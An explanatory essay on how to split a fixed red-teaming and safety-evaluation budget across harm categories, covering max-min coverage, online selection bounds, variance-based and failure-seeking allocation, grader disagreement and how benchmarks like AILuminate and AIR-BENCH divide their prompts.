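# Spreading a fixed red-teaming budget evenly across harm categories, and whether the worst-case bounds for online selection limit it

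## The problem: a fixed number of tests and many kinds of harm

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team testing an AI model plays a malicious or vulnerable user and tries to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or encouragement to self-harm. The attackers may be people, other AI models, or both. Safety evaluation also includes benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the main advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks is that a red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested.

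A test consists of an input to the model, the model's response, and a judgement of whether the response was acceptable. The input may be one question, a long conversation, or a task for an AI agent.

Evaluators sort their tests by kind of harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with 12 categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide or self-harm. Five more cover other kinds of harm: nonviolent crime, infringement of intellectual property, defamation, hate and breaches of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law, are hazards only in some settings. Each category has a definition that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. Under privacy, for instance, a model may repeat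 publicly available information about a person but may not give out their login details or bank-account number.

Other evaluators divide harms differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release test results, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing firm's results, has nine risk areas. Ghosh and colleagues let users of their standard drop sexual content and specialised advice where the application makes them harmless, which leaves ten categories. The number of categories, d, is therefore partly the evaluator's choice, and it can grow fast. Covering each of Anthropic's 16 policy areas in each of the seven languages would require 112 categories.

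The category with the fewest tests matters because a category nobody tests produces no failures, which can look like safety in a table of results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk is no sign that the risk is low, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

### Why the tests run out

Evaluators have limited resources, and expert time is usually the scarcest. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, call their form of red-teaming "resource intensive" in time and money, and doubt that less wealthy organisations can use it at scale. They also expect the burden on each expert to grow, because people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous a more capable model's answers are, and each successful attack on a more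 robust model may take more effort.

Grading the responses also costs money. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) estimates that a human grader needs about 15 minutes per scenario to read about four responses, score them on six dimensions and classify the failures. Grading 108 scenarios would therefore take 27 hours and cost $540 at $20 an hour, or twice that with a second grader to check the first. An automated run over the same scenarios cost $0.17 and took 12 minutes, but automatic grading is less valid on nuanced judgements, so people still have to recalibrate the grader from time to time. Ghosh and colleagues similarly use an ensemble of language models to grade the responses in their benchmark, and check the grades against human ratings of a small share.

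Time with the model is also limited. Red teams often test an unreleased version in the weeks before launch, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings on an early version may be obsolete once the developer updates it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Anthropic reports that one such evaluator, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests, all concerning a single kind of harm, the exploitation of known software vulnerabilities.

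Running a model on a short question costs little, but long tasks are expensive. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs thousands of dollars. Researchers who automate attacks therefore still have a limited budget. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search with explicit constraints on budget and coverage, and compares attack methods across six categories under the same budget.

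When a test costs a fraction of a cent and a machine can grade it, an evaluator can often avoid the problem by running more tests. This is harder when a person has to review the results or each run takes a long time, so the example from here on counts human review slots.

### Twelve hundred slots and twelve categories

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of K = 1,200 review slots to cover d = 12 harm categories. An even split gives each category K/d = 100 slots. At 15 minutes a slot, the review takes one person 300 hours and costs $6,000 at the wage above. The official AILuminate test set is ten times as large, with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per category. That size is feasible because machines do nearly all the grading.

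The coverage of a category is the number of selected items that carry its label, and one item may carry several labels. For example, a request for help finding a stranger's bank details and emptying the account belongs under both privacy and nonviolent crimes, so it uses one slot but adds one to the coverage of each category. The 12 coverages can add up to at most 1,200 if no item has more than one label, or 2,400 if items may have two. The largest number of labels on any item, written s, therefore matters a good deal.

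### How tests reach the evaluator

Some tests are written for a harm category chosen in advance. MLCommons hired three main suppliers to write the AILuminate prompts and required them to spread the prompts evenly across the hazard categories. At Anthropic, internal policy experts write a specification for each test conversation that describes a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and a model then plays that user.

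Evaluators also draw tests from a stored pool. MLCommons drew its practice set and its confidential official set at random from one group of prompts. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests taken from real use of its products and from human red-teaming. An evaluator with a pool can count what is in it before choosing tests, and can later swap one test for another.

Items can also arrive in a stream, one after another, with the evaluator having no control over what comes next. Examples are submissions to a public red-teaming competition, reports to a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for the flaws they find) and conversations that a filter flags in a live product. Streams can be enormous. Gray Swan counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, so an evaluator with 1,200 slots could look at about one conversation in 7,000.

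If the evaluator can save every submission until the competition closes, they can treat the stream as a pool and choose from all of it at the end. Selection is harder when an item is lost unless a reviewer takes it immediately, for example because a privacy rule requires the company to delete flagged conversations within hours.

### The vocabulary of online selection

Theorists call this hard case online selection. "Online" means that the decision-maker accepts or rejects each item as it arrives, without seeing later items, and cannot change the decision afterwards. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, by Hu, Li and Wu, is the work most directly relevant to evenness across categories. In their model, the decision-maker sees each item's labels on arrival, may accept at most K items, and does not know how many items will come.

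They first study max-min coverage, which aims to make the coverage of the least-covered category as large as possible. A selection with 107 items in each of eleven categories and 20 in privacy scores 20, while one with 60 in every category scores 60, even though it leaves 480 of the 1,200 slots unused if each item has one label. This is a severe standard because the total doesn't count toward the score. An evaluator who wants equal precision or the most failures found would divide the budget differently.

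We can judge a selection policy by comparing it with the hindsight optimum, which is the best max-min coverage that someone who knew the whole stream in advance could achieve. This optimum depends on what the stream contains. In the running example, where each item has one label, it is at most 100, or at most 40 if only 40 privacy items arrive.

Suppose that on some stream hindsight gives the worst-off category 100 items and the evaluator's policy gives it 20. The ratio on that stream is 20/100 = 0.2. Had the stream contained only 40 privacy items, with plenty of everything else, the same 20 would have been half of what was possible, a ratio of 0.5. The competitive ratio of the policy is the worst such ratio over all streams with d categories:

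$$\text{competitive ratio}(d) = \inf_{\text{streams}} \frac{\text{policy's max-min coverage}}{\text{hindsight optimum}}$$

The symbol inf, for infimum, means the greatest value that no stream's ratio falls below. The formula leaves out streams on which the hindsight optimum is zero. A perfect policy would score 1. A single stream with a ratio of 0.2 shows that the policy's competitive ratio is at most 0.2, but good results on a thousand streams don't guarantee a good result on the next one. A policy may make some of its choices at random, so in the numerator Hu and colleagues use each category's average coverage over those random choices. A policy can therefore score well and still give the evaluator a lopsided sample in a particular run.

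An impossibility bound is a proof that no policy has a competitive ratio above some value. The literature calls such a result either an upper bound or a lower bound, depending on what is measured. Suppose a theorem states that no policy can guarantee more than 0.2 of the hindsight optimum. This is an upper bound on the fraction a policy can guarantee. If we instead measure the loss, as the hindsight optimum divided by the policy's result, the theorem is a lower bound, because it states that this factor is at least 5 in the worst case. "Lower bound" can also refer to a proof that a particular policy always secures at least a given fraction of the optimum, which shows what is achievable. Hu and colleagues call an impossibility result an "upper bound" in one place and an "impossibility bound" in another, and the second term is harder to misread.

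### From recruitment to red-teaming

Hu and colleagues prove two such bounds for max-min coverage. If the decision-maker does not know exactly how many items of each category the stream will contain, no policy has a competitive ratio better than order 1/d, meaning 1/d times a constant that does not depend on d. If the decision-maker knows those totals, the limit rises to order 1/√d. For 12 categories, 1/d is about 0.08 and 1/√d is about 0.29. If the constant were 1, which the theorems do not establish, the neglected category in the running example could end up with 8 items without known totals, or 29 with them, on a stream where the best selection in hindsight would have given it 100. For 112 categories, the two fractions are about 0.01 and 0.09.

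The worst-case bounds apply to red-teaming only where their assumptions hold, so they don't by themselves show that even coverage is hopeless or that finer lists of harms make it worse. Hu and colleagues wrote about recruitment and crowdsourcing. Their examples are a focus group for a television pilot and a panel for a research survey, where an organiser with a fixed headcount wants each demographic group represented and has to decide on each candidate immediately. The algebra stays the same if we replace candidates with test items, demographic groups with harm categories and headcount with review slots. But applying the results to red-teaming is still an inference, because the algebra doesn't show that red-teaming meets the assumptions.

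Several of the assumptions behind the bounds look doubtful for red-teaming at first sight. A candidate whom the organiser turns away may be gone for good, while a rejected prompt usually stays in a file and can be used later. When tests are written to order, there is no stream of arriving items to select from. The bounds also assume adversarial arrivals, meaning that the items and their order are as bad for the selection policy as they could be. Red-teamers are trying to break the model, and few of them have any reason to arrange their submissions so that the reviewer ends up with too few privacy tests.

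The theory may understate one difficulty for evaluators. A recruiter can often read a candidate's profile off an application form, but the harm category of a long conversation may become clear only after somebody has read it, which uses up the review slot.

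## Choosing what should be even: tests, precision or failures found

Max-min coverage depends only on how many tests each category gets, not on their results. An evaluator may care more about how precisely the tests measure each category's failure rate (the share of tests on which the model behaves unacceptably), or about how many serious failures they find. The best way to divide the budget depends on which of these aims the evaluator has. The comparison below assumes for now that the evaluator chooses each test's category, as someone who writes the tests can.

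### Three objectives

Let $n_k$ be the number of tests in category k. If each test has one label, these counts add up to the budget K. Max-min coverage looks for the counts that achieve

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_d}\ \min_k\ n_k$$

The answer is K/d tests in every category, and the evaluator can work this out without knowing anything about the model.

Precision does depend on the model. Suppose each test in category k has the same chance $p_k$ of producing a failure, independently of the others. If we score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, the variance of a single result is $\sigma_k^2 = p_k(1-p_k)$. It peaks at 0.25, when the model fails half the time, and approaches zero as failures become very rare or nearly certain. The failure rate observed over $n_k$ tests has variance $\sigma_k^2/n_k$. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the observed rate and the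 true one. An evaluator who wants the worst-measured category to be as precise as possible solves

$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_d}\ \max_k\ \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

The solution gives each category a share of the budget proportional to its variance:

$$n_k = K\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

To see why, let R be the largest of the d values $\sigma_k^2/n_k$. Every category k has at least $\sigma_k^2/R$ tests, so the budget K is at least $\sum_j \sigma_j^2/R$, and R is therefore at least $\sum_j \sigma_j^2/K$. The proportional split achieves this minimum. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrate the problem with an online poll. Visitors agree about some products and disagree about others, so the pollster should show the divisive products more often.

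An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can give a failure in category k a severity weight $w_k$ and maximise the expected weighted total:

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_d}\ \sum_k w_k\, p_k\, n_k$$

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses a version of this objective for AI agents. It gives tasks that involve an irreversible action a weight of 5 and tasks that only look something up a weight of 1. If the failure rates were known and fixed, the best plan would be to spend the whole budget on the category with the highest $w_k p_k$.

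### One budget, four failure rates

The table compares the three objectives for a budget of 1,000 tests and four categories in which the model's true failure rates are 50%, 10%, 2% and 1%. The variances are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0196 and 0.0099. All failures are assumed to be equally severe, and the counts are rounded.

| Allocation | Tests at 50% / 10% / 2% / 1% | Worst standard error | Expected failures | Chance of seeing no failure in the 1% category |
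|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 3.2 points | 158 | 8% |
| Proportional to variance | 677 / 244 / 53 / 27 | 1.9 points | 364 | 76% |
| Most failures | 1,000 / 0 / 0 / 0 | no estimate for three categories | 500 | 100% |

With equal counts, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points in the 50% category and 0.6 in the 1% category. Moving tests from the categories where failures are rare to those where they are common brings every standard error to 1.9 points. This is a clear improvement by the precision objective, but 1.9 points is nearly twice the failure rate of the 1% category. With 27 tests in that category, the lowest rates the evaluator can observe are 0%, 3.7% and 7.4%, and the evaluator will observe 0% about three times in four.

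Much of the trouble comes from measuring precision in percentage points. An evaluator might instead want each standard error to be the same fraction of its category's failure rate. The number of tests in each category should then be proportional to $(1-p_k)/p_k$, which gives about 6, 57, 310 and 627 tests and nearly reverses the allocation. Each standard error is now about 40% of the true rate, or 0.4 points in the 1% category and 20 points in the 50% category. Aiming for equal precision therefore doesn't determine the allocation until the evaluator specifies whether the precision is absolute or relative.

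The failure-seeking plan is just as sensitive to the severity weights. It puts all 1,000 tests in the 50% category unless a failure in the 1% category counts for more than 50 times as much. If it does, they all go to the 1% category, where the evaluator should expect ten failures. The plan therefore depends entirely on judgments such as whether helping with a nerve agent is 40 or 60 times as bad as an insult, which few people could say.

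### Sampling when the variances are unknown

The evaluator doesn't know the four failure rates before testing, so they have to estimate the variances from early results and adjust the allocation along the way. Theorists treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each category corresponds to a machine, and each test to one pull of its arm.

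The obvious method is to put the estimated variances into the proportional formula after every test. This can go badly wrong. If the first ten tests in a category all pass, the estimated variance is zero and the formula never sends another test there. Carpentier and colleagues avoid this by replacing the estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true variance is unlikely to exceed. Their simpler algorithm tests each category twice and from then on always tests the category with the largest value of

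$$\frac{1}{n_k}\left(\hat{\sigma}_k^2 + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_k}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}_k^2$ is the variance estimated so far, and $\delta$ is a small number that sets how conservative the bound is. The square-root term is a safety margin that shrinks as results accumulate. It is large for categories with few tests, so the algorithm returns to them even if they have looked safe.

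At the budgets of a human review, the margin can be much larger than the estimate. With the value of $\delta$ that the theorem uses for 1,000 tests, the margin after 250 tests in a category is still about 0.56, although the variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.25. Even with perfectly accurate variance estimates, the rule would give the four categories in the example above about 293, 249, 230 and 228 tests. This is close to an equal split, and the largest standard error would be 2.9 points. With a smaller margin, the rule would adapt faster but would be more likely to abandon a category too early.

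With a large enough budget, the algorithm's error comes close to the best possible worst-case squared error. That best error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, and Carpentier and colleagues prove that the algorithm's excess over it shrinks as $1/K^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. But their bound on the excess grows when some category has a very small variance compared with the rest. A second algorithm with a tighter margin removes this weakness for results that follow a bell curve, but Carpentier and colleagues could not prove the same for other distributions.

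Their simulations suggest that two-valued results are harder for the algorithm. When outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal probability, a sample whose average is close to the truth also has a high estimated variance, so the algorithm adds tests where the estimate is already good rather than where it is bad. Red-team results are also two-valued. In a category with rare failures, a lucky run of passes makes both the failure rate and the variance look too low, so the algorithm would move on to other categories while its estimate is wrong.

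Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, asked how much any method must lose by not knowing the variances. They define the loss as the fraction by which the largest $\sigma_k^2/n_k$ exceeds its ideal value. They proved the first lower bound for this objective that covers every class of distributions with finite variance. When the categories have similar variances, the unavoidable loss is of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, and a known upper-confidence-bound method comes within a logarithmic factor of it. When one category's variance dominates, a gap remains between the lower bound and the method's loss. The loss also depends on how quickly a change in variance can be detected from the data, which for pass-or-fail results becomes slower as failures become rarer.

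For 12 categories and 1,200 slots, $\sqrt{d/K}$ is 0.1. If the unknown constant multiplying it were 1, the worst category's variance would be 10% above the ideal, and its standard error about 5% above. This increase is small compared with the bounds for online selection. The evaluator can ask for another privacy test at any time, whereas the recruiter in Hu and colleagues' paper has to wait for a suitable candidate.

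Graders can also be noisy. A language model may give the same response two different scores, and an evaluator can reduce this noise by averaging repeated gradings. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide a fixed number of gradings among responses to minimise the largest error in any response's average score. Their method grades every response equally often during a warm-up phase, then gives each further grading to the response for which the upper bound on score variance, divided by the number of gradings so far, is largest.

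To test this, Saha and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rate 1,000 responses 30 times each on four qualities such as helpfulness, then drew gradings at random from those ratings. When GPT-4.1 nano graded helpfulness, the worst error after 50,000 gradings was 0.27 with the adaptive method and 0.41 with equal allocation, which still had an error of 0.29 after 100,000. They conclude that their method needs about half as many gradings as equal allocation to reach the same error, but their full results are more mixed. The adaptive method always did better at the same budget, but with 50,000 gradings it beat equal allocation with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations of grader and quality, and did worse in the other four.

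The length of the warm-up mattered a lot. In the main experiments it took 20,164 gradings, about 20 per response. When a different setting cut it to 10,807, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 gradings the advantage over equal allocation had vanished. Harm categories would probably need a longer warm-up, because twenty tests of a category with a 1% failure rate have an 82% chance of showing no failures, and that result gives little information about the category's variance.

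Adaptive methods also need differences among the options they choose from. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many benchmark prompts produce the desired behavior with at least a given probability, and its method chooses which prompt to run again. On two sets of agent tasks, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order. On the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, it had no significant advantage when the probability threshold was 95%, because GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. When the threshold was 80% or lower, a few runs were enough to show that the easy prompts met it, and the method saved 54–84% of the runs.

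### Going where the failures are

Many red teams would rather find failures than measure failure rates. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming loop with a fixed number of rounds. The loop first gathers evidence across its risk categories, then devotes more of the remaining budget to those that produce failures.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury measured how much such a strategy can gain. They used 70 customer-service scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking, from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. Separate copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as the agent and the customer. Each scenario had between 6 and 17 recorded trials, 824 in all. They then replayed these records, giving an allocation policy the next recorded result each time it chose a scenario. They repeated this for 30 shuffled orders and compared every policy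 with an oracle, which picks the most valuable trials after seeing all the results.

The main policy uses Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it keeps a probability distribution over the failure rate, based on the results so far. It draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's severity weight and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the policy to run it. The policy also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from features such as whether the task involves a payment.

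With 50 trials, the policy recovered 86% of the severity-weighted failures that the oracle found, against 25% for uniform allocation. The figures were 80% and 26% at 100 trials, 90% and 37% at 300, and 99.7% and 81% at 700. The gap must close at 824 trials, when every policy has used every recorded trial. A simple rule that usually picks the category with the highest product of severity and observed failure rate recovered 82% at 50 trials, so most of the early lead came from using severity and past results rather than from sophisticated sampling.

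Maji and Ghose Chowdhury found that uniform allocation used about 34% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recorded data, while the adaptive policy used 2.8% of its first 50 trials on them. Avoiding those trials helps someone who needs to show a developer serious failures within days.

However, the score gives full credit for finding the same failure again. The authors' figures for cost and failures per dollar imply that the adaptive policy found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, against 22 for uniform allocation. The rest of its lead in score came from severity, since nearly all of its failures had the top weight. Those 44 failures could have come from a handful of scenarios run repeatedly. The authors acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

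The choice of agent probably helped the adaptive policy too. GPT-4o failed in more than 40% of the recorded trials, so a few runs were enough to tell many weak scenarios from strong ones. An agent that failed once in a hundred trials would pass nearly all of the first 50, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from, though the severity weights would still steer it towards irreversible actions. The study covers one agent in one airline setting, which is quite different from red-teaming a well-defended model for rare, severe harms.

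### The case for equal counts

Concentrating the tests can leave a category unexamined. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn users of their method not to take the resulting lack of failures for safety, because a scenario that received few trials is unexamined at that budget. Even the 24 scenarios without a recorded failure may not be harmless, since 17 passes in a row, the most any scenario could have, are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16% at the 95% confidence level.

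Equal counts also protect against mistakes in the evaluator's assumptions. If the severity weights are wrong, a failure-seeking policy avoids the categories they undervalue and never collects the results that would expose the mistake. An equal split fixed in advance, like AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category, doesn't depend on weights or early results.

Even allocation also makes models simpler to compare. Kher and colleagues point out that if an adaptive method divides its budget among prompts differently for each of two systems, part of the estimated difference between the systems comes from the allocation. They propose choosing prompts jointly for both systems. In a simulation with a budget of half a run per prompt for each system, joint selection identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts. Adaptive allocation can therefore work for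 comparisons if the evaluator plans it for that purpose.

Uniform allocation covers every category if the budget is large enough, but it may not test each one enough to find rare failures. With 50 trials for 70 scenarios, it left at least 20 scenarios untested. In the running example, each of the 12 categories gets 100 tests, but a category with a 1% failure rate would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. Raising the chance of seeing at least one failure in that category to 95% takes 299 tests.

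Setting a minimum number of tests per category keeps most of the precision and most of the chance of finding rare failures. In the four-category example, suppose the evaluator reserves 150 tests for each of the two rare-failure categories and splits the other 700 between the 50% and 10% categories in proportion to variance, which gives them about 515 and 185. The largest standard error is then 2.2 percentage points, slightly above the 1.9 points under the optimal allocation without a minimum. The chance of seeing no failure in the 1% category falls from 76% to 22%. Unless the evaluator is confident about the failure rates beforehand, setting a minimum seems a better default than either extreme.

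### When graders disagree about failures

Precision and failures found both depend on what counts as a failure, and red-teamers have not agreed on that. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

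They then applied eight automatic graders to identical responses, 520 from each of two small open models under the same attack. The share of attacks counted as successful ranged from 1.9%, by the classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, to 7.7%, by OpenAI's moderation tool. Both figures are for the same 520 responses by Llama 3 8B, for which one of the authors, grading by hand, found 5.0%. For Llama 2, the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and the moderation tool 3.5%, so Llama 2 was the more vulnerable model by the classifier's results and Llama 3 by the moderation tool's. The difference between the models under the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

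Some of the disagreement is about values. Graders can judge whether the model did what the attacker requested or whether its answer could plausibly hurt anyone. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The failure rate also depends on the cutoff. When a grader scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

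Other disagreements were clear errors, and they were concentrated in certain kinds of harm. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human grader did not count as failures, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool has no category for misinformation and missed many failures of that kind. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 failures that the human grader found in Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests.

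Under an adaptive allocation, such errors would skew the number of tests each category receives. A failure-seeking policy that used the moderation tool as its grader would send extra tests to weapons, where the model had refused, and take them from misinformation, where it had failed. Allocating for precision has the same weakness. A category with an apparent failure rate of 7.7% has nearly four times the variance of one with 1.9%, so the proportional formula would give it nearly four times as many tests. Wrong grades also distort the reported rates under equal counts, but every category still has its planned number of responses, which the evaluator can regrade with a better tool. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the grader against a small human-labelled sample, which is especially worthwhile before using its grades to allocate the budget.

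### Even on average or even in the sample

An evaluator who wants equal counts but selects items at random still has to decide whether to judge evenness before the draw (ex ante) or on the sample actually obtained (ex post). Suppose there is one review slot and 12 waiting items, one from each category, and the evaluator picks an item at random. Each category has an expected count of 1/12, so the policy is perfectly even ex ante. After the draw, one category has a test and eleven have none, so the smallest count ex post is always zero.

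In symbols, ex ante evenness looks at the left side of the following inequality and ex post evenness at the right:

$$\min_k \mathbb{E}[n_k]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min_k n_k\big]$$

The inequality always holds, because the smallest count in any single draw is no larger than the count of any category. The gap can be as wide as the budget allows. If an evaluator draws one category at random and gives it all 1,200 slots, every category has an expected coverage of 100, but the smallest count is zero. If the evaluator instead draws a category separately for each slot, the expected coverage is still 100, but the smallest count is typically about 84.

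Ex ante evenness is a reasonable aim when the same lottery runs many times and the results accumulate, as in a daily review of flagged conversations. It is a poor aim for a single test before a model's release, because the evaluator has to report on the sample that was drawn. Hu and colleagues still build their theory of max-min coverage on the ex ante version because, they say, it makes the hindsight optimum tractable. The computation assigns each item i a selection probability $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to at most K. The expected coverage of a category is the sum of $x_i$ over the items with its label. Finding the best probabilities is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. A standard rounding procedure then draws at most K items with exactly those probabilities.

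In the ex post version, the goal is to find the actual set of K items whose smallest coverage is as large as possible. Hu and colleagues prove by reduction that this is computationally hard, showing that a fast method for it would also solve three-dimensional matching quickly. Three-dimensional matching starts from three groups of m elements each and a list of permitted triples, each with one element from every group. The task is to decide whether some m of the triples cover all 3m elements without overlapping. This problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with m, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

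The matching problem becomes a sampling problem if each element is a harm category, each permitted triple is an item with three labels, and the budget is m items. With m = 4, there are 12 categories and the sample contains four items. Those items carry 12 labels in total, so they cover all 12 categories only if no two items share a label. The best possible smallest coverage is therefore 1 if a perfect matching exists and 0 if not, so any method that finds the best sample also solves the matching problem.

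Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help. Suppose a method guaranteed only 1% of the best possible smallest coverage. Whenever the best is 1, the method would have to return a sample whose smallest coverage is above zero. Coverage is a whole number, so the smallest coverage would be 1 and the sample would be a perfect matching. Randomized methods face the same problem. If one guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best smallest coverage on average, it would find an existing perfect matching with at least that probability, and repeating it would soon find one. Hu and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that a fast method of this kind exists.

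These results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of categories, and they rely on items with three labels. If every item has one label, an evaluator with a stored pool can take up to 100 from each category. If items have up to three labels, 12 categories allow only 298 label combinations, and items with the same combination are interchangeable for coverage. The evaluator then has to choose how many items to take with each combination, which standard integer-programming software can usually do. The linear programme gives an upper limit on how large the smallest category count can be, so the evaluator can check how close the chosen sample comes to that limit.

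## Writing the tests or drawing them from a pool

In most red-teaming, the evaluator first chooses a harm category, such as privacy, and then writes a test for it, commissions one or looks for one in a file. With 1,200 slots and 12 categories, they can get 100 single-label tests per category. This equals the hindsight optimum, so there is no online loss.

Adding categories doesn't change this. With 112 categories, each would get at least ten tests, with 80 slots left over. Ten tests are few, but that is because of the size of the budget. Even with hindsight, there wouldn't be enough slots to give every category an eleventh.

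The evaluator can also correct mistakes. If 20 of the 100 privacy drafts are duplicates or belong in another category, the evaluator can order 20 more, provided somebody notices before the faulty drafts use up review slots.

### Choosing from a stored pool

Drawing 1,200 items at random from a pool reproduces the pool's imbalances. If 2% of the items concern privacy, the sample will have about 24 of them. It is better to count the labels first and draw separately from each category. If the pool has only 40 privacy items, the max-min objective doesn't determine how to use the remaining slots once every category has 40. A sensible rule is to raise the next-lowest category as far as possible, which gives each of the other 11 about 105. The evaluator could also write 60 more privacy tests to bring every category back to 100.

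Items with several labels complicate the choice, because one slot can then add to several coverages. The linear programme with which Hu and colleagues define the hindsight optimum finds the best selection. Let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if item i carries the label of category k and 0 otherwise, and let $x_i$ again be the selection probability of item i, which one can also read as the fraction of the item that the evaluator selects:

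$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i a_{ik}\,x_i \ge t \quad \text{for every category } k,\\
& \sum_i x_i \le K,\\
& 0 \le x_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every item } i.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint keeps every category's coverage at or above t, so maximising t raises the lowest coverage. Solving the programme requires the full list of items, which an evaluator with a pool has from the start but a recruiter gets too late.

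A small example shows how overlapping labels help. Suppose there are 12 slots and three categories: violent crime, nonviolent crime and privacy. The pool has plenty of single-label items in each category, and four items labeled both nonviolent crime and privacy. With single-label items alone, each category gets K/d = 12/3 = 4.

A selection of 12 items that includes all four overlapping ones carries 16 labels, so the smallest coverage among the three categories is at most 16/3, or 5⅓. The programme reaches this limit by selecting the four overlapping items, 5⅓ violent-crime items and 1⅓ single-label items in each of the other two categories. A real sample needs whole items, and rounding down gives the four overlapping items, five violent-crime items and one single-label item in each of the other two categories. Every category then has a coverage of 5, and one slot is left over.

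With six overlapping items, the evaluator could select all of them plus six violent-crime items, for a coverage of 6 in every category. A seventh overlapping item would not raise the lowest coverage, because no item has both the violent-crime and privacy labels, so with 12 items selected, at least one of those two categories has a coverage of 6 or less. A coverage of 8 in every category would take 24 labels, or two on every selected item, and violent-crime items have only one.

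The gain therefore depends on which categories overlap. With 1,200 slots and 12 categories, plenty of items that cover both privacy and nonviolent crime would raise the minimum per category only from 100 to 109. If the pool has enough two-label items to match all 12 categories into six pairs, the minimum rises to 200.

With double-counting, though, a refusal may reveal little about one of the harms in a prompt. If a model refuses a request that combines fraud with stolen personal data, it may be refusing because of the fraud, and the evaluator learns little about how it handles personal data. AILuminate assigns each prompt to a single hazard, but the response can still be unacceptable under a different one. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to decide only whether the response was unacceptable under any hazard, so a failure may not be the kind of harm the prompt was meant to test.

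### How real test sets divide their prompts

AILuminate comes closest to the even split, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each of its practice and official sets. MLCommons also required its suppliers to balance prompts between simulated users who ask for something harmful outright and those who know a little about AI safety and offer an excuse, such as being a researcher. Neither type represents an expert attacker who adapts to the model's answers, so the evenly split sets include no prompts for that kind of user.

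In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) spread fewer prompts over a far longer list. They extracted 314 specific risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and produced 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk. Language models drafted the prompts and people edited them until each risk had five to ten base prompts. The researchers then reworded every base prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority.

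They also compared three earlier benchmarks with their list, using 45 broader categories that group the 314 risks. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older test sets, covered 32 of the 45, HEx-PHI covered 23, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three had prompts on automated decision-making, such as deciding whether a bank customer qualifies for a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all address it. An evaluator who split a budget evenly over any of those benchmarks' own categories would have given this risk no tests.

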